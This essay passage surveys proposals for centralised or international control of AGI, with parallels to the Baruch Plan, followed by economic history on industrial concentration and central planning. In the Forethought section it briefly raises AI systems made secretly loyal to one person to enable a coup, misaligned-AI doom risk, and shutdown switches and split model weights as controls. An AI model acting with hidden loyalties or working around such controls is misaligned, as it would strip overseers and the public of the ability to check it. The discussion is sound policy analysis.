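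Wiblin compared viatopia to the founding of a country, where people may agree on a procedure before they agree on laws. MacAskill took up the example of the US Constitutional Convention of 1787. As he recalled it, about 40 people debated for three months and settled on procedures that left later generations free to argue and experiment. The Convention is a more mixed precedent than this suggests. Congress had called it only to revise the Articles of Confederation, and the delegates met in secret. They also shielded some provisions from amendment. One stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, when it expired. Another guarantees every state an equal vote in the Senate unless that state consents to give it up, so Wyoming still has as many senators as California, which has more than 60 times as many people.

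Preventing lock-in is paradoxical because a rule that keeps the future open has to be hard to change, or the next government will repeal it. MacAskill calls such rules "lock-out", and his main example is a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. The first settlers might gain a lead that nobody could overtake, so a ban would give people more time to think about who should own space. But it would bind every country and company for three generations, and somebody would need enough power to stop a launch.

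Expiry dates partly address the risk that a temporary authority becomes permanent. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes starting with very short commitments. The leading country might pause frontier AI development for a month, and renew the pause for another month if it needed longer. Once it had safe human-level AI, it might invite every country to a one-month convention, which could adopt a constitution for a single year and then renegotiate it. One commenter pointed out that a series of ever longer constitutions might gradually lead to lock-in, which is also how MacAskill thinks a brief dictatorship could become permanent. Another commenter expected opponents to treat a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one. Requiring renewal is a safeguard only if some of the people who must approve it would gain from letting the arrangement lapse.

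In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal", because both sound liberal in the abstract but risk becoming illiberal in practice. They would rather adapt markets and democracy to new conditions. They are also less worried than MacAskill that whoever reaches space first will keep it, because owners tend to sell resources to people who can make better use of them, and governments can break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil. But the owner of a distant star system, unlike Standard Oil, might be beyond the reach of any court.

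### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to put the technology under international control. A group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, had concluded that inspection alone would fail, because peaceful and military programmes use much the same materials and plants. The group proposed an international authority that would own or control uranium mines and any plant able to make bomb material, and license safer activities to individual countries. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if a government seized those on its own soil, other governments would have warning and plants on theirs.

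Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it stricter. On 14 June he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that violators must face swift and certain punishment, which no country should be able to veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The Soviet Union later offered periodic inspection of declared plants, but never accepted international ownership. On 30 December the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it then stalled in the Security Council.

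The two sides disagreed about the order because it determined who would bear the risk. Baruch's terms required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its programme while the Americans still had bombs, and to trust an authority in which America's friends would have a majority. Gromyko's terms required the Americans to disarm and trust a closed country not to build a bomb in secret. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the first Soviet reactor started up five days before the Commission voted.

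Acheson thought the punishment clause was both provocative and useless, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. Stalin might have rejected softer terms too.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, a less ambitious arrangement, did better. In force since 1970, it recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Five other countries have acquired nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and the total is still well below that.

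### One AGI project or several

AI again raises the Acheson group's question of whether one authority should run the dangerous work itself or supervise others who do it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether western countries (in practice, mostly the United States) should replace their competing AGI projects with one. Forethought finds the answer very unclear, but its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

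A single project would have no western rival to beat, and so less reason to neglect safety. Forethought expects only a modest benefit, because regulation could also restrain a race, and competing companies scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling western computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution at the crucial stage. But China might respond by pooling its own computing power or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

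Concentrating AI development in a single project could also either strengthen or weaken security. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, has the model. One project would offer fewer systems to attack and could use the government's best defences, but it would also be a more tempting target. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than several smaller projects combined.

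Forethought is more confident about the danger of concentrated power. A sole developer would have no competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It could keep its best systems to itself, since no rival would be selling better ones, and it would work more closely with the president. All of this would make a coup easier, for example through AI systems secretly loyal to one person. A charter could require the developer to sell access and submit to oversight, but the developer may lose nothing by ignoring it, since there would be no rivals to take its customers.

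Forethought also expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and less innovative. It denies that a single project is inevitable, because if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can take half the revenue and still make a profit. Governments could stop the leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

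Several readers replied that this underestimated the danger from AI itself. One compared each extra project to another draw from Bostrom's urn, where one bad draw could be catastrophic. But extra projects add to the danger only if their risks are at least partly independent, and projects that use similar methods may all succeed or fail together. Another reader observed that concentrated human power matters only if humans stay in control. Forethought puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and accepts that its verdict could be wrong if the risks from AI outweigh those from concentrated power.

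Readers also disputed the details. One argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them and employ more people who might leak. Another thought centralising would greatly slow AI development, citing nuclear fusion, where supporters of one reactor design won most of the funding for decades. Someone else suspected fusion had centralised because it was hard. One reader had stopped weighing the benefits of a government-led project after considering whom the president might appoint to run it.

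The best designs may lie between the two. Forethought suggests a central project that would carry out only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with competing companies to adapt and sell. Alternatively, several projects could continue but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. Both designs resemble the Acheson group's division between dangerous activities and safer ones.

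### An international project

MacAskill is tentatively in favour of centralising if several democracies share control. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he compares such a project with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| US government project | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; shares benefits; perhaps a larger lead | More bureaucracy; secrets harder to protect |
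| Private companies under regulation | Less racing; more time to deal with risks; better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
| UN-led project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; less prone to deadlock | Less legitimate; less likely to include China |

This conflicts with the 2024 paper less than it appears to. In the interview, MacAskill said he had a strong view only on the first comparison, and was "agnostic and confused" about whether an international project would be better than private companies. He gives more weight to a monopoly's ability to slow down than the 2024 paper does, and thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable.

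One proposed model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. It started in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States a majority share. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of the benefits of sharing control could come from giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States ran the AGI project from day to day.

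The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Outsiders that also refrained from training such models would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that did not refrain would lose all AI-related trade. China could join, but not as a founder. The arrangement would be interim, and a permanent one would replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

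Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other founders 15 per cent between them, and countries in good standing 10 per cent, with the remaining 23 per cent for sale. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

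The second condition matters more than it seems. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and those shares were not counted, the United States would have more than two-thirds of the remaining votes, and only the need for the other founders' consent would restrain it. To enforce that requirement, MacAskill proposes that every founder have a switch that can shut down the data centres, and that each hold part of the encrypted model weights, which they could unlock only if two-thirds of them agreed.

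Wiblin said some people had called the plan dystopian because an American-led project would get rid of all its competitors. MacAskill acknowledged "a huge tension". He argues that although any one democracy might become authoritarian, five are unlikely to do so together. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance that all five did would be about one in 3,000. But the countries wouldn't be equal partners. The United States would control everyday decisions and have half the data centres on its soil, so if it turned authoritarian, much would depend on whether the switches worked.

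The plan also has the Baruch Plan's problem with the order of concessions. China would have to stop its most advanced training while an American-led project went on to build superintelligence, in return for money and promises. MacAskill offers outsiders more than Baruch did, but they would have to believe that a project powerful enough to ignore its promises would keep them. The United States may be just as hard to persuade, even though it would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips, and its partners could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. MacAskill concedes that many of these demands are very unlikely to be met today, but expects countries to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close.

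### Where governments and laboratories stand

As of early October 2026, no government appears to have made a binding commitment to share control of advanced AI with another. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among the subjects it covers. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it morally binding.

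Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a continuing dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement does not limit what either country may build.

The laboratories have gone a little further in their statements. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Companies can withdraw such promises, as Anthropic did in February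 when it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act, a binding law on developers of frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the Act gives other countries no vote on what an American laboratory builds.

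## Whether industry has moved towards central control or towards markets

Treaties and wars can centralise power, and ordinary business might too. Around 1900, many socialists thought this was already happening. They saw firms merging into trusts and joining cartels, and concluded that a modern economy would end up under a single management whatever anybody wanted, and that people would only have to decide who should own it.

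If they were right, the case for one controlling power is stronger. The pre-emption argument depends on the assumption that somebody will take control anyway, and a steady drift of industry towards one centre would support that. Giant companies would also have shown that a central office can run what it controls. Bostrom reasons in a similar way when he forecasts a singleton from the growth of political units. The history of industry can't settle whether he is right about politics, but it is a well-documented case of people extrapolating a trend towards larger organisations to its limit.

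### The forecast of one big factory

Karl Marx explained in the first volume of *Capital* (1867) why he expected ownership to gather in fewer hands. Large firms can usually undersell small ones, so competition ruins many small capitalists, and credit helps the winners to buy what is left. Mergers concentrate ownership far faster than reinvested profits could. Marx knew that capital also splits up, as when heirs divide a fortune or a new business breaks away from an old one, but he thought the pull towards centralisation was stronger than ever. The process would reach its limit when one capitalist or one company owned everything, though he didn't say any society would get that far.

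The Austrian economist Rudolf Hilferding explained in *Finance Capital* (1910) how cartels might spread from one industry to the next. Suppose a smelter spends 80 to make pig iron that it sells for 100. The iron-ore mines then form a cartel and raise their prices, so the smelter's costs rise to 90 and its profit halves. New mines are too expensive for competitors to open, so the cartel survives. The smelters can protect themselves by buying mines, or by forming their own cartel to bargain with the miners and raise the price of iron. Either way, their customers' profits fall next, and those customers face the same choice.

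Hilferding saw no absolute limit to this process. It would end in a general cartel, with one body setting the output of every industry. Prices would serve only for bookkeeping, money could disappear, and the cartel's owners would keep whatever they didn't distribute to everyone else. But each step would work only if customers couldn't find another supplier or a substitute, and the cartel's members sold no more than they had agreed to.

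Karl Kautsky, a leading theorist of German social democracy, wrote that capitalism tended to turn the whole economy into "one colossal undertaking" with a single master, according to *The Marxian Theory of Concentration*, a chapter of Ludwig von Mises's *Socialism*. In *Imperialism* (1916), Lenin found evidence of this in German banking. The six big Berlin banks had 42 establishments in 1895 and 450 in 1911, and he thought such networks were turning thousands of scattered firms into a single national economy.

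The next year, in *The State and Revolution*, Lenin predicted that the whole of society would become "a single office and a single factory", with equal work and equal pay. He thought capitalism had already made the necessary accounting so simple that anyone who could read and do basic arithmetic could do it, though he treated the work of engineers and agronomists separately. He saw the single factory as a stage, and expected the state to wither away once everyone had learned to run it.

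This forecast claims both that firms will become larger and fewer and that managers will take over from markets more of the work of moving goods from one stage of production to the next. Either could happen without the other, but both would have to happen for the economy to become Lenin's single factory.

### How managers replaced merchants

In the early nineteenth century most American producers were small. In *The Vanishing Hand*, the economist Richard Langlois (2002) describes an economy connected by general merchants, who bought and sold almost anything profitable. Transport was slow and expensive. Even in the early twentieth century, economists estimated that hauling a bushel of wheat ten miles along a dirt road cost more than shipping it from New York to Liverpool. Production was also slow, so a late delivery did little harm.

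Alfred Chandler, an influential historian of American business, argued in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that the railway and the telegraph moved American industry from coordination by markets towards control by managers after about 1850. The railways were the first to need managers, because trains running in both directions on a single track will collide unless somebody schedules them. The companies therefore hired salaried managers and set up chains of command. Once trains could reliably bring in materials and carry off goods, factories could run much faster.

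Cigarettes are one of Chandler's examples. By the late 1880s one machine could make about 120,000 a day, matching the output of 40 skilled workers rolling by hand. Fifteen machines could have supplied the whole American market of 1880. James Duke, who adopted the machine early, had to build his own sales network to sell so many cigarettes and his own buying organisation to supply the machines with tobacco. In 1890 he and his main rivals merged to form the American Tobacco Company, which the Supreme Court broke up in 1911.

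In a fast factory, a shortage at one stage soon stops all the others. Langlois calls absorbing such shocks "buffering". Merchants and craftsmen once did this by improvising, but managers later took it over, often by bringing suppliers and distributors into the same company. Chandler called his book *The Visible Hand*, meaning these managers, in reply to Adam Smith's "invisible hand" of the market.

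### Ford and General Motors

Henry Ford went further than most industrialists in bringing his supply chain under one company's control. In 1917 he began building a plant on the River Rouge, near Detroit, which employed about 100,000 people by 1929. It had its own docks, power station, steel mill and glassworks, and Ford also owned iron and coal mines, forests, ore ships and a railway. In *Today and Tomorrow* (1926) he claimed that iron ore could go from the mine into a finished car in about 81 hours. But Ford still bought parts and materials from thousands of other firms.

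Rubber was harder to bring inside the company. In 1922 Britain, whose Asian colonies grew most of the world's supply, began restricting exports to raise the price. This put Ford in much the same position as Hilferding's smelters, and he responded as they would have, by setting out to produce his own supply. In 1927 he acquired about 2.5 million acres beside the Tapajós, a tributary of the Amazon, and the next year his company began building a plantation and a town called Fordlandia there.

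Managers brought in American-style houses and time clocks, and tried to ban alcohol. In December 1930 workers rioted after a change in how the canteen served meals, and wrecked much of the town. The trees also did badly, because Ford's managers planted them in close rows, where a native leaf fungus spread easily. Wild rubber trees in the Amazon grow far apart, which slows the fungus. The company started again at a second site downriver. In 1945 it sold both sites to the Brazilian government for about $250,000, after spending some $20 million.

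By then the original problem was long gone. High prices had encouraged Dutch colonies to grow more rubber, and Britain gave up its export limits in 1928, the year Ford's ships arrived. The price of rubber fell from more than a dollar a pound in 1925 to less than five cents by 1932. The fungus would have troubled any plantation in the Amazon, so Fordlandia's failure can't be blamed entirely on central control. But an independent rubber company with such poor results would probably have run out of money long before 1945, whereas Fordlandia could keep drawing on Ford's profits from cars.

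General Motors also owned many of its suppliers, but it gave its managers more freedom. Under Alfred Sloan, who became president in 1923, divisions such as Chevrolet, Buick and Cadillac each built and sold their own cars. Head office allocated capital, set a price range for each division, and compared the divisions' returns. Dealers reported their sales every ten days, which helped the divisions match output to demand. Langlois describes this kind of decentralisation as a way for large companies to imitate the market.

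In 1921 Ford sold about 55 per cent of American cars and General Motors about 13 per cent. But Henry Ford had built his system around one car, the Model T, and when he replaced it in 1927 he had to stop production for about six months while his engineers refitted the factories. By 1940 General Motors had nearly half the market and Ford less than a fifth. General Motors left more decisions to people close to the customers, but both companies planned on an enormous scale, so its success was not a victory of markets over planning.

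### American factories for Soviet planners

Soviet leaders admired American industry, and during the first five-year plan, which began in 1928, they hired American firms to help build their own. In 1929 they hired Albert Kahn, the architect of many of Ford's buildings, to design a tractor factory in Stalingrad. American firms made the factory's steel frame and shipped it there for assembly. Kahn's company then opened an office in Moscow, where between 1930 and 1932 it supervised the design of more than 500 factories and trained thousands of Soviet engineers and draughtsmen. The company left after a dispute over payment in foreign currency.

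In May 1929 Henry Ford signed a contract with the Soviet government, which agreed to buy 72,000 vehicles over four years for about $30 million. In return, Ford supplied designs and technical help for a factory at Nizhny Novgorod that was planned to make 100,000 vehicles a year. The factory opened in January 1932, and the government renamed the city Gorky later that year. The factory built versions of Ford's new Model A car and the matching truck.

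Soviet planners were copying Ford just as he was losing to General Motors. This made some sense, because they wanted long runs of one standard truck and their customers could not turn to a competitor, so the factory could keep building much the same truck for years. Lenin would have seen the appeal of a plant that turned raw materials into trucks under one management. But Ford's Rouge plant had worked inside a market economy, and the contract could not include the thousands of firms that sold Ford parts or the competitors that eventually forced him to change his car.

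### When a firm makes and when it buys

Ronald Coase, a young British economist, visited Ford and General Motors while travelling in America in 1931 and 1932. Lenin had said that Russia would run its economy as one big factory, and many western economists said this was impossible. Yet managers in the West seemed to plan some extremely large factories well. Coase recalled in his 1991 Nobel lecture that this had puzzled him. He wondered why firms exist at all if markets work, and why the whole economy isn't one firm if planning works.

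Coase argued in "The Nature of the Firm" (1937) that buying in the market and making things in-house both have costs. A firm that buys in the market has to find suppliers, haggle and draw up contracts. A firm that makes things for itself avoids some of this, but its managers have more to supervise and make more mistakes. So a firm grows until organising one more activity in-house would cost as much as buying the same thing from somebody else.

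Suppose using the market costs a firm an extra $10 for each activity it buys in. Managing the first activity itself costs the firm $2, the second $4, the third $6 and so on, because managers' attention is increasingly stretched. The firm will manage four activities and buy the rest (a fifth would cost the same either way). If a new technology halves the cost of using the market, the firm will manage only two. If the technology instead halves the cost of management, the firm will manage nine.

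Better communications can push a firm towards either central control or markets. Langlois cites the economist Hal Varian's point that the railway and the telegraph gave rise to the giant vertically integrated firms of the nineteenth century. But the telegraph also served Manchester's cotton trade, in which many specialised firms bought from and sold to one another.

Oliver Williamson, who won the Nobel prize in 2009, explained more precisely when buying from a supplier becomes risky. If a supplier spends $1 million on tools that fit only one customer's car, the customer can later demand a lower price, because the tools are almost worthless to anyone else. The supplier may also threaten to stop deliveries when the customer has no other source. A long contract helps, but nobody can foresee every dispute. Williamson therefore expected firms to do work themselves when it needs specialised equipment,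 recurs often and involves a lot of uncertainty.

His followers' favourite case is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors under a ten-year contract signed in 1919. The contract set prices by adding a percentage to costs. In a 1978 paper, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued that Fisher had exploited this arrangement until General Motors bought the whole company in 1926. Coase went back to the records and concluded in 2000 that no such hold-up had occurred. The standard example of why firms integrate is therefore in dispute, although the general danger of hold-up is real.

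In *The Last Great Utopian*, Willoughby (2024), himself a socialist, uses Coase's theory against the Marxist forecast. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, saw that companies plan internally and thought this would prepare the way for planning the whole economy. Willoughby replies that better planning inside companies does not make it easier to plan the links between them. He argues that there will always be separate enterprises, because firms close, open and reorganise as the costs of dealing with one another change. He would start with firms owned by workers and communities, trading in regulated markets.

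### The vanishing hand

Langlois thinks the trend that Chandler described has reversed. He argues that since the 1980s, large companies have increasingly sold or closed stages of production they used to own and bought from specialists instead. Transport and communication have become steadily cheaper since before the Civil War, but Langlois writes in a later article that integration rose and then fell.

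He attributes the hump to timing. In the late nineteenth century, technology developed faster than markets. Factories suddenly needed huge, regular flows of materials that few outside suppliers could provide, so managers had to organise the flow themselves. Over the next century, incomes and trade grew, and a company that wanted engine parts, trucking or a loan could choose among many sellers. New technology also often reduced the scale a business needed. Smaller gas turbines made it practical to build smaller power stations, and microwave transmission let a newcomer, MCI, compete with AT&T for long-distance calls.

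Standards helped too. The parts of a personal computer fit together in standard ways, so one company can make the disk drive and another the screen without discussing the details. In early 2002 IBM, which had set the dominant PC standard, sold its American assembly operations to a contractor, Sanmina-SCI. Many chip companies now own no factories and send their designs to specialised manufacturers. These contractors can cope with shocks that would hurt an integrated firm, because when one customer's product fails, they can fill their factories with orders from others.

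The car industry, which had produced the Rouge, also changed. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos estimated that Toyota itself accounted for only 27 per cent of the cost of the materials, tools and parts in its cars, against 70 per cent at General Motors. Toyota relied on suppliers it had worked with closely for decades. General Motors and Ford later turned their parts divisions into separate companies, Delphi and Visteon.

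Toyota's relationship with its suppliers fell somewhere between running them as departments and choosing them by open bidding. Lamoreaux, Raff and Temin (2002), in *Beyond Markets and Hierarchies*, build their history around a range of such arrangements. They agree with Langlois that hierarchies first became more important and then less so, but they criticise Chandler and other historians for treating business history as progress towards a destination. According to Langlois, they also point out that Americans became less satisfied with standard products as they grew richer after the Second World War, which gave smaller and more flexible firms an advantage.

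Langlois said in 2002 that he aimed to explain the change, not to document it, and much of his evidence consists of examples. He cites a study of Canadian census data, which found that plants and firms had become more specialised, especially after the North American Free Trade Agreement. He chose 1880 and 1990, the dates at which his curve crosses from markets to managers and back, "more or less arbitrarily". Giovanni Dosi and several colleagues disputed the thesis in 2008, as did William Lazonick. Langlois (2008) replied that they had misunderstood it and that some of their main claims about the new economy did not stand up.

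Some of his examples are less convincing now. He described how different firms had come to make, hold and service American mortgages. That system helped cause the financial crisis of 2008, partly because firms that sold their loans had little reason to check whether borrowers could repay. Car makers have found outsourcing difficult too. Delphi went bankrupt in 2005, and in the same year Ford took back about two dozen of Visteon's plants and offices.

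Other companies have also reversed decisions to outsource. In 2005 Boeing sold the Kansas plant that made fuselages for its 737, which became Spirit AeroSystems. In 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 in flight, Boeing agreed to buy most of Spirit back. This reversal fits Coase's theory better than it fits a permanent move towards markets. Langlois allows for such cases and mentions a Swiss entrepreneur who consolidated a fragmented watch industry in the 1980s to meet Japanese competition.

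In *The Corporation and the Twentieth Century* (2023), Langlois gave politics a larger role, arguing that two world wars, the Depression and government controls had damaged the markets that large companies might have used, so managers had more reason to keep work in-house. If so, some of the growth that seemed to confirm the Marxist forecast resulted from government action rather than industrial technology.

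### Larger firms that make less themselves

The best evidence for the Marxists is that big business has become more important. In "100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration" (2024), Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann used American tax statistics to show that the largest corporations' share of the economy rose between 1918 and 2018. In "The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms" (2020), David Autor and four other economists used census data to show that the leading firms in most industries had increased their share of sales since the early 1980s.

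| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of corporations, share of corporate assets | 70% (early 1930s) | 97% (2018) |
| Top 0.1% of corporations, share of corporate assets | 47% (early 1930s) | 88% (2018) |
| 100 largest manufacturers, share of manufacturing assets | about 20% (1909) | over 50% (1970s) |
| Four largest firms in the average retail industry, share of sales | about 15% (1982) | about 30% (2012) |

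Sales, like assets, have become more concentrated. The top 1 per cent's share of sales rose by 20 percentage points between 1959 and 2018, according to the American Economic Association. Most of the increase came before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and afterwards in services, retail and wholesale trade. The results are similar when Kwon and colleagues include partnerships and sole traders.

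None of these figures measures vertical integration. Suppose a carmaker that sells $100 billion of cars a year and makes every part itself spins off its parts factories, then buys $60 billion of parts a year from them. Its share of car sales has not changed, but its own work now accounts for only $40 billion of the cars' value. The economy also has a second giant company. Large firms can therefore grow larger while managers coordinate less of the economy, so Kwon and Langlois can both be right.

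The concentration these figures show is also far from a general cartel. The United States has about six million corporations, so the top 0.1 per cent is roughly 6,000 companies. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the very largest firms, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends towards concentration. Higher concentration does not always mean weaker competition. If a national chain opens a shop in a town that had only one supermarket, the country's retail trade becomes more concentrated while the town's shoppers get more choice. Profits as a share of sales have shown no trend over the century, which is hard to reconcile with steadily growing monopoly power, although Kwon and colleagues leave the question of whether it has grown to others.

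Autor and his colleagues explain the recent rise in concentration mostly by competition. When customers can compare prices more easily, or when technology lets a good firm expand cheaply, the most productive firms take business from the rest. These firms pay out a smaller share of their revenue in wages, so labour's share of income falls as they grow. This is close to Marx's point that large capitals beat small ones, but it does not support Hilferding's further claim that the winners then stop competing and combine.

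Advanced chips are an extreme example of both trends. Nvidia designs processors for AI but owns no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. No manager runs the whole chain, but a government with authority over one of these companies can strongly influence who gets advanced chips. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. Limiting a dangerous technology might therefore require control of only one stage of production, though running an economy would require control of much more.

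### Walmart and Amazon as planned economies

Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski used the size of modern companies to argue for socialism in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). Walmart and Amazon each sell around $700 billion of goods and services a year. Inside them, managers and software decide where stock goes, and warehouses do not bid against each other for it. According to the blog post *Big Tech is Soviet*, Phillips and Rozworski conclude that Soviet planners failed because they lacked the computing power to coordinate a complex economy, and that these companies now have it.

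Phillips and Rozworski also describe a retailer that gave up planning. In 2008 Eddie Lampert, the investor who controlled the department-store chain Sears, divided it into about 30 units that had to compete for money and bargain with one another. Managers fought over advertising space and put their own units ahead of the company as a whole, which went bankrupt in 2018. Sears had many other problems, including shabby shops and competition from Walmart and Amazon. Still, its experience supports Coase's view that some activities work better under one management.

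The comparison with a planned economy is weaker on production. Walmart makes very little of what it sells. It buys from tens of thousands of suppliers, which can also sell to other shops, and its managers can see what competitors charge. Independent sellers account for about 60 per cent of the items sold in Amazon's online store. When Walmart orders too many garden chairs, it has to cut the price, and customers who dislike its chairs can go elsewhere. A planner with no competitors would have none of this information, though economists have long disputed whether it could find a substitute.

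Phillips and Rozworski are more convincing when they point out that Walmart's planning extends to its suppliers. Walmart shares sales data with them, so a soap maker can see what is selling and send more before anyone places an order. Langlois says that the computer maker Dell similarly kept close control over stages of production it did not own. Measuring planning by what each firm owns therefore understates how much of it goes on in a market economy. But Walmart's suppliers can withdraw from its plan, which the manager of the Gorky factory could not do.

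### AI and the boundaries of firms

AI could reduce both of Coase's costs. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues consider a world in which AI agents search for products, negotiate and make contracts on people's behalf. Arranging a purchase would cost much less, which would favour markets, but agents might make so many offers that they overwhelm the people and systems that have to deal with them.

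Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig expect AI to add to the pressure to centralise. They argue in "AI's Use of Knowledge in Society" (2025) that much useful knowledge has stayed with local workers because nobody could write it down, and head office could not have absorbed it even if they had. If AI can record and process that knowledge, companies have more reason to centralise decisions and ownership. In the earlier example, if AI halved both the cost of using the market and the cost of management, the firm would still take on four activities. Its boundary would move only if one cost fell further than the other.

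Even the version of the example that favoured managers produced a firm with only nine activities, because each new one was harder to supervise than the last. For a single company to absorb the whole economy, managing one more activity would have to stay cheaper than buying it, however large the company became. In a January 2025 essay on fully automated firms, Patel imagined a company that could copy its best AI managers without limit and have them share everything they learned. Managers' limited attention has restricted the size of every firm so far. Such a company might escape that limit, but it would still have to find out what its customers wanted.

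## How centrally planned economies performed

Under central planning, a government allocates resources by administrative order instead of by prices and trade. It is in much the same position as a company that has absorbed the whole economy and has no outside market from which to learn what anything costs. Economists were arguing about whether a government could manage production without market prices years before the first Soviet five-year plan. Anyone who wants a single power to manage production has to assume that this is possible.

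### Prices without a market

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not compare the costs of different ways of producing goods. He allowed that people might trade the goods they received for their own use. If smokers regularly gave five cigarettes for a cigar, officials would learn how much people valued one relative to the other. But the state would own every mine, machine and factory, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices.

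Mises gives the example of a new railway. It would make transport cheaper, but building it would use up iron, coal, machinery and labour. A private company can express the savings and the resources in money and compare them. A planner has only a list of unlike quantities, and has to guess whether the savings justify the resources used.

Many socialists wanted to use hours of labour as the common unit. Mises replied with an example in which a unit of some raw material takes an hour to produce. One product needs two units of the material and eight hours of further work, and another needs one unit and nine hours. Both take ten hours of labour in total, but the first uses twice as much of the material, which matters a great deal if the material is scarce.

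He conceded that planners could manage without prices if nothing ever changed, because they could keep repeating whatever the market economy had last done. He also thought that the state enterprises of his day got by because the private firms around them supplied prices and new techniques. Communist governments later got some of the same help by basing the prices in their trade with one another on world-market prices. A planner who controlled the whole world would have no foreign prices to copy.

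Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, responded to Mises's challenge in 1936 by proposing that a planning board find prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for each input, and the managers of state factories would look for the cheapest way to produce at those prices. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over. Suppose it prices steel at 50 a tonne, and factories order 120 tonnes while the mills offer only 100. It raises the price to 55, the factories cut their orders to 110, and the mills offer 110. The board has found a workable price without solving any equations and without private ownership of the mills.

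No country ever tried this, and Poland got Soviet-style planning after the war. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought economists were wrong to assume that somebody already had the data and to ask only how to calculate the answer. In reality, the relevant facts are scattered among many people and often stay true only briefly. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows of a surplus stock that would cover an interruption in supplies. Statistics lose such facts because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and somebody may need to know those differences.

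With prices, people don't have to know most of this. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin goes up and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why the price rose. Some switch to other metals, whose prices then rise, so the users of those metals economise too. Lange's board could send a similar signal, but only when it next revised its list, and only for the categories on it.

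Hayek's argument depends on conditions changing and on planners needing to know local details. He accepted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, so his argument is weaker against a central programme to vaccinate children than against a central plan for shoe production.

In an essay published in 1967, two years after his death, Lange argued that computers had made his scheme look old-fashioned. He wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, without the delays and slumps of markets. He still saw a use for markets in selling consumer goods and in economies with too many commodities for any computer to handle. But like his planning board, the computer would need somebody to supply the numbers, which Hayek thought was impossible.

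### Kantorovich's shadow prices

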